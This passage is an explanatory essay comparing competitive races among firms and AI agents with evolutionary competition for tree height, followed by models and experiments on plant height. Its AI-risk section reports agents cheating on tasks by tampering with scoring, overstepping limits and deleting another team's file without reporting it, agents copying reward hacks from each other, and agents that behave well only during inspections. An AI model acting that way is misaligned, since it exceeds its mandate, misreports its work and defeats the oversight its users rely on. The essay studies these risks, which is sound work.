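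Retailing in the 1990s is the best evidence on the other side. In *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that nearly all of the productivity growth in American retailing came from new establishments displacing much less productive ones that closed. Their 2006 version, *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, emphasises national chains, whose new stores displaced independent shops. Selection eliminated those independent firms, but much of the turnover took place inside firms, as chains closed some of their own stores and opened others. A new store can get its layout, suppliers and software from its parent company, so it resembles an offspring more than most things in business do.

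Even in retailing, the pattern did not last. *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) follows the industry from 1987 to 2017. New establishments, especially those of existing firms, drove growth in the early years, but by the final decade most of it came from establishments that stayed open.

The broadest estimate, by Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), covers all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. *How Destructive is Innovation?* concludes that most growth came from existing firms, and that improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction, in which one firm's innovation displaces another firm's product. An NBER summary of their research, *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?*, attributes about 25% of growth to creative destruction, based on data from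 1976 to 1986 and 2003 to 2013. The researchers infer these results from patterns in job creation and loss, without observing the innovations themselves.

On balance, this evidence favours learning, but selection also matters. Foster, Grim and colleagues compared several methods and found with each that the movement of business between establishments played a significant role. The two processes are also hard to separate, because a manager may copy a rival out of fear that the firm will otherwise close. These studies measure overall productivity, so they can't show how any single technology spread or whether firms gained from it.

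### How a race can spread by imitation

Even if the sceptics are right that firms change almost entirely by learning, a race can happen, because imitation can spread a practice in the same way as selection.

Let *x* be the share of firms that have adopted AI, *A* the profit of an adopter and *B* the profit of a firm that has not adopted. In each period, every firm looks at one other firm at random. If the other firm earns more, it copies that firm with a probability of *k* times the difference in profit. Firms that have not adopted make up 1 − *x* of the total, and each has a probability *x* of looking at an adopter. The share of adopters therefore rises by

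Δ*x* = *k* *x* (1 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Now suppose that firms don't copy each other, but gain or lose market share according to how their profit compares with the average. This resembles the models of selection that Dosi and colleagues set out to test. Let *x* now be the adopters' share of the market. Average profit is *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B*, so adopters exceed it by (1 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If their share grows in proportion to that excess, it follows the same equation. The other firms shrink towards nothing under selection but all survive as adopters under imitation.

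If firms compete in pairs with the payoffs from the two-tree game, an adopter earns seven units against a non-adopter and two against another adopter. A non-adopter earns five against another non-adopter and nothing against an adopter. Adopters earn two units more on average than non-adopters, however many firms have already adopted, so firms keep copying them until all have adopted. Average profit falls from five units to two, even though each firm gains by copying and none goes out of business.

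Managers, unlike trees, can anticipate that their rivals will copy them. Suppose two firms each earn five units a year. If one adopts AI, it will earn seven a year until its rival does the same, and two a year after that. Over ten years, holding back would bring it 50 units. Adopting would bring it 20 units plus five for each year of its lead, so it would gain only if the lead lasted more than six years. If rivals can copy within months, a far-sighted manager would rather hold back. But this reasoning works only if the manager trusts the other firm to wait as well. If the rival is about to adopt anyway, a firm that holds back will earn nothing until it catches up.

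## The view that the comparison understates the risk

Some writers on AI risk think that the comparison with trees and antlers is too mild, because a race for height wastes a great deal of wood but a race to delegate could also let AI agents take over. A trunk only holds up leaves and uses up wood, while an AI agent that handles a firm's purchasing chooses suppliers, spends money and may pass part of the work to other agents. If the agent does well, rival firms could be running copies of it the following week, whereas a tree can pass on its height only to its own seedlings. Developers and customers also keep some versions of an agent and drop others, so the agents themselves go through a kind of selection.

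### Selection among the delegates

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks makes the fullest case that selection will act on AI agents. His argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection acts on any population with variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread.
2. AI agents will meet all three conditions.
3. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection strong, and will weaken the safety measures that might have held it in check.
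4. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism will not hold between AIs and people.
5. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and people could lose control of their future.

The three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin and don't require genes. Agents will vary because firms will adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. A careless firm might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking the law. New versions will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods. Imitation is also enough to pass on traits, as when Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. To show why some agents would spread more than others, Hendrycks imagines one that is easy to switch off and another so entangled in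 a firm's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The entangled agent is more likely to survive, even if it has no desire to survive.

"Selfish" is a technical term here for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Hendrycks thinks an AI that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often selfish in this sense. The definition is broad enough that ordinary accounting software would sometimes meet it. That makes the fourth step easier to accept, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming.

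Selection among AIs could be very fast. Suppose firms replace all their agents every week, and for every 10 copies they make of each law-abiding agent, they make 11 of each lax agent, one that breaks the law when it can get away with it. The ratio of lax agents to law-abiding ones then grows by 10% a week. If 1% of agents are lax at the start, about half are lax after 48 weeks. The same change would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years.

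Hendrycks also considers why such agents might still treat us well. Animals help their relatives because relatives tend to carry the same genes, but AIs are not related to us. Animals also help those that can return the favour, but if AIs did the same, it would protect us only while we had something to offer. A very intelligent AI might work out what is right, but this would protect us only if moral truths exist, following them is good for us, and the AI acts on them.

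Hendrycks gives an example of a delegation race that risks disaster. Two countries are at war. Each expects to lose if only its enemy gives AI more control over weapons, and each puts the risk of losing control of its own AI at 10%. Both might accept that risk. If they do, and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control, and neither has gained an advantage. By contrast, a tree that grows another foot uses more wood but doesn't put the whole forest at risk.

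### Breeding or running wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are only a minimum, and that selection can be more or less like the kind that shaped wild animals. In the wild, variation arises blindly and mostly in small steps, and animals inherit their traits from their parents. AI developers borrow ideas from one another, redesign whole systems at once, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication. Dog breeders have competed for centuries, and if buyers want docile dogs, the competition makes dogs more docile.

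They therefore disagree with Hendrycks mainly about who controls the copying. They agree that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with domestication too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and replies to them. The three argue that nobody has central control over AIs that anyone can download and modify, and that some users will select for virality or skill at attack. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people choose the traits, as thousands of separate farmers did with medieval crops. The three also object that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect their control over the animal, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence. Boudry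 replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they are weak evidence about agents with access to a bank account.

Breeding also works only on what the breeder can detect. In the example of the lax agents, inspectors would need to find and delete one lax copy in every 11 to cancel the lax agents' advantage. That becomes harder once selection favours lax agents that behave well during inspections. Hendrycks compares them to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during tests. Boudry thinks apparent deception by today's models largely reflects the human stories they learned from. He also thinks developers train it out when they see it, but his answer doesn't cover deception they miss.

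Boudry expects that if some AIs did go feral, they would be hard to eliminate, because each failed attempt would spare the ones best at evading control, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. As a precedent for what would follow, he cites the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never ended in catastrophe.

### How often delegates cheat

A delegate can do something other than its job without escaping. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping limits (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space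 in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Among 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Differences this large suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains a model, which fits Boudry's view. But even at the lowest rate, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming the chance on each task is independent of the others. Rates in everyday work could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

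These results are good evidence of variation between agents, the first of Lewontin's conditions. They don't show whether cheating helps a model spread. A firm that can see the cheating will probably buy another model, while one that counts only completed tasks might prefer the model that cheats.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the work had passed, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,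 compared with 2% of the rest.

Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing between lineages makes AI development less Darwinian. In Vaid's experiments, borrowing spread a trait that no developer had chosen. This resembles the way practices spread among firms by imitation, but here the imitators are the AI systems to which work is delegated. The experiments don't show that the trait would survive into the next version of a model, where developers would have another chance to remove it.

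### Losing influence without a revolt

AIs that never cheated could still leave people worse off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if each AI did what its user asked.

On this view, institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can ignore them more. If AI did most of the work, every state and firm could be in that position.

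Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give AI more authority, and countries to face the same competitive pressure. One result could be relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than ever but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

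Governments could tax the profits from AI and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Strikes and protests would also lose much of their force once workplaces and police were automated.

The harm in this account falls mostly on people outside the race. A bull elk bears the burden of its own huge antlers, but a firm that replaces its workers could prosper for years while those workers lose income and influence. Alexander's coffee pickers are in the same position. This is more like tall trees shading the grass beneath them than competing with one another. The harm could be much worse than wasted wood, but it doesn't show that the competing firms themselves lose by delegating.

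Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AIs being selfish, so the domestication argument doesn't answer it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, gives a more direct reply. It points out that these scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while some essential work still needed humans, the people who did that work would keep some bargaining power.

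The argument is also hard to test early. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be evidence against their argument. They suggest tracking more direct signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Their historical claim is plausible, but a government's dependence on its people has never been a strong protection for them. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, governments that relied on their people have still committed genocide.

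### Abilities that a partner takes over

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train staff for it and students less reason to learn it. Skills then decline before the software is ready, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. Nothing similar happens with tree trunks. A closer parallel in biology is organisms that stop doing a job for themselves because another organism does it for them.

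Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, and the larvae eat the host. Most animals turn spare sugar into fat, but in 2010 Bertanne Visser and colleagues reported that adults of most parasitoid species they tested did not gain fat even when they had plenty of sugar. The larvae take ready-made fat from the host, so a mutation that damages a wasp's own fat production does little harm. The loss may be only partial, since Joachim Ruther and colleagues reported in 2021 that 13 species could still make some fatty acids from sugar.

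Aphids live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids that animals can't make. *Buchnera* bacteria inside the aphid's cells supply these amino acids. Most aphids can't reproduce normally without the bacteria, and the bacteria can't live outside aphids. *Buchnera* has lost most of the genes its free-living relatives have, so the organism that does the work has become the more dependent one.

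The Black Queen hypothesis, which Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed in 2012, explains how such dependence can arise even between organisms that merely live near each other. It is named after the queen of spades, the card that players of Hearts try to avoid. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus* lacks an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, which is toxic to it. Other microbes remove the peroxide to protect themselves, which also protects their neighbours. A cell that loses the enzyme saves the resources needed to make it, so the loss spreads. But some microbes have to keep the enzyme, or the peroxide would poison them all.

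An organism can't easily reverse such a loss. While the partner is present, restoring the ability uses resources and brings little benefit, so selection doesn't favour it. Meanwhile, further mutations accumulate in the unused genes. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate for complex cells of at most one in ten billion per DNA letter per generation. At that rate, a particular letter would change back at most about once in ten billion births, and two particular letters would change back together at most about once in 10²⁰ births. A gene that has disappeared entirely can't be repaired.

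Firms can rebuild an ability on purpose, so a firm that dismisses its accountants but could hire others next month has lost very little. The parallel holds only if the firm could once do the work, stopped because AI did it, and could no longer do it to the old standard soon enough to survive if the AI became unavailable. A bank could partly test this last condition by switching off its AI software for a week.

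One firm's loss matters less if others still have people who can do the work, but all of them may stop training newcomers. Trained staff can leave for a competitor, so each firm would rather its rivals did the training, much as each microbe does better if its neighbours remove the peroxide. A shortage of accountants would normally raise their pay and bring in trainees. If AI hides the shortage, firms may not notice it until the software fails, and training replacements takes years.

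The parallel with aphids fails because *Buchnera* cannot live without its host, whereas an AI supplier with thousands of customers can do without any one of them. Suppose an in-house team costs a firm three units a year and AI costs one. The firm dismisses the team, and rebuilding it would cost ten units. Returning to staff would then cost 25 units over the next five years, so the supplier could raise its price to almost five units a year before the firm would switch back. That is more than the firm paid before it delegated. Rival suppliers would prevent this if the firm could move between them cheaply.

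A partner can also do harm without leaving. Hendrycks gives the example of gut bacteria, which help people digest food but can multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors. Reef corals have a more stable relationship with the algae inside them. The corals shelter the algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material the algae make. Hendrycks doubts that people could maintain such an exchange with advanced AI, because people would have little to offer it.

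### Where the three views part

Frank and Dawkins think much of the effort spent on competition is wasted because rivals cancel out each other's gains. Their critics reply that schools teach students as well as rank them, and that rivalry can bring lasting improvements. Kulveit and colleagues consider waste secondary, since an efficient economy could still stop serving people.

They also disagree about whether races stop. Dawkins's forest stops growing at some height, even if that height is bad for the trees. Hendrycks sees no such point for AI, because agents that improve and copy themselves could keep the competition going without people. Boudry thinks human breeders can set the limit, as long as they control the copying.

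The comparison with antlers holds only if firms lose by delegating to AI once their rivals have done so too. Sceptics point out that a firm with better AI than its rivals may prefer to keep racing rather than agree to a truce. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, delegation could make firms very profitable and still ruin their former workers.

The last dispute is whether competitors can hold back. Frank trusts taxes and enforced limits, while Shermer doubts that regulation is needed. Hendrycks calls for unprecedented cooperation between companies and between countries, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

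## Why trees grow taller than serves the forest

In 1982 the botanist Thomas Givnish worked out what height natural selection should favour in forest herbs, which compete for light and divide their growth between leaves and the stems that hold them up. A herb slightly taller than its neighbours catches more light but has less material left for leaves, and at some height the two effects cancel out. If a whole patch has that height, a taller plant loses more from having fewer leaves than it gains from extra light, and a shorter one loses more from shade than it gains from extra leaves. Neither can spread, so the height is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

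Symbols make it easier to compare this height with the group optimum. Let *W*(*v*, *u*) be the fitness of a plant of height *v* whose neighbours all have height *u*. At the stable height, a very small change in *v* alone makes no difference to *W*:

∂*W*/∂*v* = 0 when *v* = *u*

If every plant changes height together, *u* changes too, and the effect on each plant is ∂*W*/∂*v* + ∂*W*/∂*u*. The first term is zero at the stable height, and the second is negative because taller neighbours cast more shade. Every plant would therefore do better if all of them were a little shorter. This is true whatever resources a stem requires, as long as taller neighbours do more harm than good. We can't infer from this alone how far the stable height is above the group optimum.

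### What later models added

David King extended the argument from herbs to trees in 1990, weighing the light that a taller tree gains against the wood it has to build and maintain. In an earlier model, published in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games* (1985), Iwasa, Cohen and León found that the stable height rises with the density of trees and the amount of leaves on each one. It falls when height takes more of a tree's resources and when crowns are deeper, presumably because growing another foot lifts only a few of a deep crown's leaves above the neighbouring trees.

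If crowns are thin enough, the model has a stable mixture of heights. All the trees have the same fitness, because the wood that shorter trees save makes up for the light they lose. Lindh, Falster and colleagues (2018), in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, note that this was the only model in Falster and Westoby's 2003 review that produced such a mixture. Most forests have shorter species growing under the canopy, so a theory that allows only one height is incomplete. Newer models that follow trees from seedling to death, and let disturbances clear patches of forest, also produce species that mature at different heights. In some models where plants compete only with their nearest neighbours, shorter plants can sometimes invade a population at the stable height.

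How tall plants grow also depends on how much of their light they have to share. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* compares two imaginary communities. In the first, plants share all their light, and taller plants replace shorter ones until growing tall leaves no resources for reproduction. In the second, each plant has some light to itself. A taller plant then partly shades its own leaves, so extra height is only half as beneficial. The race stops earlier, at a height where plants still reproduce, though much less than they would if they were all short.

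### One equation for the race

Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016), in *On strategies of plant behaviour*, put these ideas into a single equation. They wrote it for roots that compete for nutrients and then extended it to stems and leaves that compete for light. A plant's payoff, which is also its rate of increase, is

*G* = [*v*ᵅ / (*v*ᵅ + (*N* − 1)*u*ᵅ)] · *H*(*r*) − *cv* − *d*

| Symbol | Meaning |
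|---|---|
| *v* | what the plant invests in competing, such as stem |
| *u* | what each of its neighbours invests |
| *N* | the number of plants that share the resource, including this one |
| *r* | total investment, *v* + (*N* − 1)*u* |
| *H*(*r*) | the group's total harvest, which rises with *r* but by less and less |
| *c* | the cost of one unit of investment |
| *d* | losses that the plant has to make good however much it invests |
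| α | the asymmetry of competition |

The fraction in brackets is the plant's share of the harvest. If α is 1, a plant that makes a tenth of the total investment gets a tenth of the harvest. Roots work roughly like this, since a unit of root takes up about as much on a large plant as on a small one. If α is 2, a plant that invests twice as much as its only neighbour gets four-fifths of the harvest instead of two-thirds. Competition for light is strongly asymmetric, so its α is above 1.

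To find the stable investment, we differentiate *G* with respect to *v* while holding *u* fixed, and then set *v* equal to *u*. At that point each plant has 1/*N* of the harvest, and one more unit of investment raises its share by α(*N* − 1)/(*Nr*). The extra unit pays for itself exactly when

(1/*N*) · *H*′(*r*) + α · ((*N* − 1)/*N*) · (*H*/*r*) = *c*

*H*′(*r*) is the amount that one more unit of investment adds to the total harvest, and the first term on the left is this plant's share of it. The second term is what the plant takes from its neighbours, which depends on the average harvest per unit invested, *H*/*r*, on the proportion of the plants that are neighbours, and on α, which magnifies the gain. A plant benefits as much from a unit of light that would have reached its neighbour as from one that nobody was using, but only the unused light adds to the group's harvest.

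The group would get the highest net return by investing until *H*′(*r*) = *c*. A plant on its own does this, because the second term disappears when *N* is 1. A plant with neighbours invests past that point. The average return is higher than the return on the last unit, so the plant can still gain by taking from others when the increase in the total no longer justifies the investment.

### A forest that splits 100 units

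Morris and colleagues also work out an extreme case in which the plants harvest everything available, an amount *R*, however much they invest. *H*′(*r*) is then zero and only the second term remains. In this case height yields nothing for the group, so investment only moves resources from one plant to another. With *N* plants, total investment settles at α*R*(*N* − 1)/(*Nc*).

The number of plants can change as well. A population grows while *G* is positive and shrinks while it is negative, so it settles where *G* is zero. Putting the two conditions together gives the stable number of plants and their total investment:

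*N*\* = [−*R*(α − 1) + √(*R*²(α − 1)² + 4α*Rd*)] / 2*d*

*r*\* = (*R* − *dN*\*) / *c*

Suppose that *R* is 100 and that *c* and *d* are both 1. The table shows the result for four values of α.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plants that persist** | 100 | 51 | 10 | 2 |
| **Units spent on competing** | 0 | 49 | 90 | 98 |
| **Units spent by each plant** | 0 | 1 | 9 | 50 |

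When α is 0, every plant gets the same share whatever it invests, so none invests anything. A hundred plants live on one unit each, which just covers their losses. When α is 1, ten plants remain. Each receives ten units, invests nine in competing and needs the remaining one to cover its losses. If one of them invested ten units, its share would rise to 10.99, leaving it about 0.01 units worse off. Investing eight would leave it worse off by about the same amount. When α is 2, about two plants persist, and together they invest 98 of the 100 units in competing. As α increases further, the population approaches a single plant and the total investment approaches 99 units.

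The average plant only just replaces itself in every column of the table, so examining one tree would not reveal the loss. The columns differ in how many plants the same resources support. Morris and colleagues therefore expect strong competition for light to produce a few large trees, and competition for nutrients to produce many smaller plants.

Most of the loss already occurs when α is 1 and each plant gets only its proportional share. In the two-tree game, both trees stayed short unless the taller one took more than eight of the ten units, because a tall trunk used three units all at once. Here a plant can invest slightly more than its neighbours and take slightly more from them, so even a weak advantage is enough to start the race.

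The plants would not save resources if wood took less to grow. If *c* fell to 0.5, ten plants would still persist when α is 1, but they would grow 180 units of stem instead of 90, using the same 90 units of resources.

The waste is smaller if investment adds something to the harvest. Suppose ten plants harvest 100*r*/(*r* + 25) units between them, with *c* and α both equal to 1. The group does best by investing 25 units, which yields a harvest of 50 and leaves 25 before each plant's fixed losses. The stable investment is about 68 units, which yields 73 and leaves only 5. The extra 43 units of investment raise the harvest by 23, so the plants invest nearly twice what they gain.

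### How the theory compares with real forests

In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategy Carbon Allocation to Foliage, Wood, and Fine Roots* (2011), Dybzinski, Farrior and colleagues built a more realistic model and compared it with measurements. Trees in the model divide the carbon from photosynthesis among leaves, fine roots, wood and seeds. Fine roots take up nitrogen in proportion to their mass, and a tree's nitrogen limits how many leaves it can build. Wood lifts young trees out of the shade and into the canopy, where they can reproduce. Dybzinski and colleagues then calculated which division of carbon is an ESS.

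Where nitrogen is limited, the stable amount of leaf also gives the stand its fastest growth, but the stable amounts of fine root and wood do not. Stands with fewer fine roots would grow faster, but trees with more roots could invade them. Dybzinski and colleagues think the difference comes from how much neighbours overlap. Tree crowns in a closed forest hardly overlap, presumably because branches damage one another in the wind, so each tree has the light above it largely to itself. Roots intermingle, so a new root can take nitrogen that would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring tree.

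The measurements came from 152 mostly temperate stands, and Dybzinski and colleagues did not use them to build or adjust the model. The model predicts, and the data show, that stands that put a larger share of growth into wood put a smaller share into fine roots, while the share for leaves hardly varies. Ecologists had usually described a trade-off between roots and everything above ground, including leaves, so the model was unlikely to match the data by accident.

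The model did much worse on absolute amounts. It predicts that fine-root growth falls as the total growth of the stand rises, but in the data both mostly rise together. It also predicts that trees on the most fertile soils will have no fine roots, which is wrong. Dybzinski and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that water and other nutrients are always abundant.

This evidence gives the theory moderate support. The model sets a tree's height from its trunk diameter by a fixed rule, so the data test how trees divide their carbon, not whether they grow taller than is best for the stand. A survey of existing forests could hardly settle that question, because their trees evolved in competition. Experiments that grow plants with and without neighbours test it more directly.

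In the same model, with the parameter values Dybzinski and colleagues use, a canopy tree with three square metres of leaf above each square metre of ground puts about 45% of its growth into wood (trunk, branches and thick roots). On richer soil, with 4.5 square metres of leaf, the figure is about 75%. Among the stands they examined, five with exceptionally high wood growth put between 53% and 76% of all growth into wood above ground. Ordinary stands probably put less into wood, so about half is a reasonable estimate. Not all of that half is due to competition, since a tree without competitors would still need some wood.

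### Why the race stops

The race ends because each extra metre of height takes more wood than the one before. *Plant strategies for greatest height* describes Greenhill's rule that the greatest height a trunk can reach without buckling under its own weight is proportional to its radius to the power of 2/3. A trunk that doubles in height and keeps the same margin of safety must therefore become 2.8 times as thick and contain 16 times as much wood. Even a 10% increase in height takes about 46% more wood.

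Water transport may also limit how tall trees grow. Evaporation from the leaves pulls water up the trunk under tension, and gravity adds 9.8 kilopascals of tension for every metre of height, about a tenth of atmospheric pressure. Too much tension causes gas bubbles to form and block the flow. Even before that, leaves short of water can't expand fully or photosynthesise well. George Koch and colleagues took measurements high in the redwoods of northern California, including a tree of 112.7 metres, and estimated in 2004 that the species could reach 122 to 130 metres without mechanical damage.

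Netting (2009) disputed that estimate in *Limitations within "The Limits to Tree Height"*. In *A response to: Limitations within "The limits to tree height"*, Koch and Sillett defended using blocked water channels to measure the limit, because trees repair them slowly and seldom completely.

*Height does not impair the hydraulic system of the tallest tropical dipterocarp* (Bittencourt, Scheire and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened the general claim that height strains a tree's water supply. The study covered 38 trees in Malaysian Borneo, from 7.7 to 71 metres tall, belonging to five species of dipterocarp, the tallest family of flowering trees. The water vessels at the base of a 70-metre tree were 2.2 times as wide as those of a 10-metre tree, which was probably enough to offset the longer distance the water had to travel. Leaves higher up could also withstand more tension before wilting.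 During a severe drought in 2023 and 2024, tall trees did not lose more growth than short ones.

The tallest of those trees was still more than 40 metres shorter than the tallest redwoods. *Axial variation of xylem conduits in the Earth's tallest trees*, a study of redwoods, giant sequoias and Australian mountain ash between 86 and 105 metres tall, notes that vessels can't widen indefinitely, so the compensation that works in Borneo might fail at greater heights. But *Why trees aren't taller* (2011) suggests that a tree with the plumbing of a drought-tolerant shrub might reach 200 metres. On that view, redwoods stop where they do because the benefits of growing taller haven't outweighed the drawbacks, not because water can't rise any further.

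Evidence from Australia suggests that both limits matter, in different places. *New analysis links tree height to climate* (Tenenbaum, 2014) reports on a study in which Givnish and colleagues compared eucalypts in Victoria, where species range from about 4 feet to more than 300 feet tall. They measured carbon isotopes in the wood, which reflect how freely the leaves exchange gases with the air. If only water transport, or only the resources needed to grow wood and roots, set the maximum height everywhere, the isotopes should have been the same in wet and dry areas. They differed in the way the researchers expected if both limits applied, with water transport more important in dry places and the resources needed for wood and roots more important in wet ones. The tallest forests grow in wet places, so their height is probably limited by the increasing resources that taller trees need to grow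 wood and roots.

Wind can stop trees from growing taller much sooner. *Forest dynamics where typhoon winds blow* tracked forest height through Typhoon Mangkhut. Between 2017 and 2020, forests more than 15 metres tall lost an average of 28 centimetres of height a year, while those under 7 metres gained 3 centimetres a year. In calmer years, growth largely makes up for such damage unless the forest is too tall for its local winds.

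### Whether the wood is wasted

The fixed-harvest example treats everything spent on height as waste, but height also has benefits that don't depend on being taller than the neighbours, such as wider seed dispersal. According to *Why Trees Are Tall*, the average distance wind carries a seed is proportional to the tree's height, so doubling the height spreads the seeds over about four times the area. This makes it harder for animals to eat many of them at once and reduces competition between a tree and its offspring.

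According to the same essay, seed dispersal probably doesn't explain very tall trees. A seed needs to get beyond its parent's branches and roots, which takes much less than a hundred metres, and one that travels further is more likely to land somewhere unsuitable, such as a lake. Trees can also spread their seeds further without growing taller. A seed that falls half as fast in the same wind travels twice as far, and a papery wing to slow its fall takes far less material than doubling the height of the trunk. Dispersal probably justifies some height, but not as much as a redwood's.

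A forest also gains from stacking its leaves in layers, which uses more of the sunlight, but the layers don't need to be far apart or far off the ground. A meadow stacks its leaves within a metre of the soil. In the model of Dybzinski and colleagues, a leaf photosynthesises at its maximum rate in about a third of full sunlight, so a single flat layer at the top would leave much of the light unused. With the values they give for shading, two full layers can work at the maximum rate, and further layers still add some photosynthesis.

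*A typical eucalyptus* (2009) argues that competition makes canopies worse at using light. Many plants have more leaves than would be best for the group, and hold them too flat. Steeper leaves would let more light through to lower leaves, where it would do more good. But some of the benefit would go to rivals, because a flat leaf at the top catches light that would otherwise reach a neighbour.

A tree without rivals would still grow to some height. In the model of Iwasa and colleagues, the best crown for a lone tree is a hemisphere, which is as tall as its radius. Lindh and colleagues cite earlier work in which tall conical plants standing alone caught more light than low ones when the sun was not directly overhead. In a continuous forest, most of this advantage disappears because the slanting light that a taller tree catches would usually have fallen on the tree behind it.

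Other species benefit from tall trees even if the trees do not. Morris and colleagues suggest that the wasteful race among plants may be an accidental source of animal diversity, because it spreads leaves, stems and roots over a greater range of heights and forms. The Vindicator's *Researchers find limit to how high a tree can grow* reports that Stephen Sillett, who climbs redwoods for research, has found 30-foot hemlocks and crustaceans living in their canopies. Tall trees also store carbon, and Bittencourt and colleagues note that the tallest 1% of trees hold more than half of the above-ground carbon in forests.

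These benefits don't refute the models, which include only what a tree itself gains from growing wood. A hemlock growing on a redwood's branch doesn't help the redwood set seed. But the benefits narrow the claim that trunks are futile. Dawkins's planner, who wanted to capture sunlight efficiently, would have no tall trees, while a planner who also cared about hemlocks, crustaceans and stored carbon would keep many.

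## What happens when plants are kept from competing

Trees grow too slowly for most experiments, so biologists have tested the theory on herbs and crops, which also compete for light and soil but set seed within months. The theory predicts that a short plant among tall ones will leave fewer offspring than they do, which researchers can test by altering a few plants in a stand. It also predicts that a stand will do better if all its plants compete less, but testing that requires altering the whole stand.

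### Stems that stretch in a crowd

Many plants respond to their neighbours before those neighbours shade them. Leaves absorb red light but reflect far-red light, which is at the edge of human vision, so light reflected from a neighbour contains relatively little red. Pigments called phytochromes detect the change, and the stem grows faster, leaving fewer resources for leaves and fruit. Biologists call this response shade avoidance.

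In an experiment published in 1996, Susan Dudley and Johanna Schmitt tested whether stretching benefits a plant. They produced stretched and short-stemmed plants of *Impatiens capensis*, a North American wildflower, and found that the stretched plants were fitter at high density and the short ones at low density. Schmitt and Dudley (1996) report the same pattern in mutants and genetically engineered plants. Those that could not stretch lost fitness when crowded, and those that were always stretched lost fitness when uncrowded.

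The low-density result shows that a long stem is a burden when a plant has no neighbors to overtop, and the high-density result shows why plants grow one anyway. But each result compares plants growing at the same density, so neither shows how a crowd of short plants would do against a crowd of stretched ones.

Two studies of weeds show how much the value of stretching depends on whether it lifts a plant into the light. In one, young lambsquarters (*Chenopodium album*) received light with the far-red signal of a crowd. If they later stood in partial shade, they set fewer seeds than plants that had never received the signal, but in full sun the signal made no difference. The other study followed velvetleaf in farmers' fields. Among soybeans, which velvetleaf can overtop, selection favoured plants whose stems kept lengthening late in growth, but it worked against late lengthening among maize,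 which velvetleaf can't overtop.

### Plants that stop when they are level

In 2011, Hisae Nagashima and Kouki Hikosaka raised and lowered potted lambsquarters in a dense outdoor stand. Raising a plant above its neighbours gave it more light without any extra stem growth. According to Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand*, the raised plants grew upwards more slowly and stayed at about the height of their neighbours, even though they could have caught more light by growing taller. This suggests that extra height is not always worth having.

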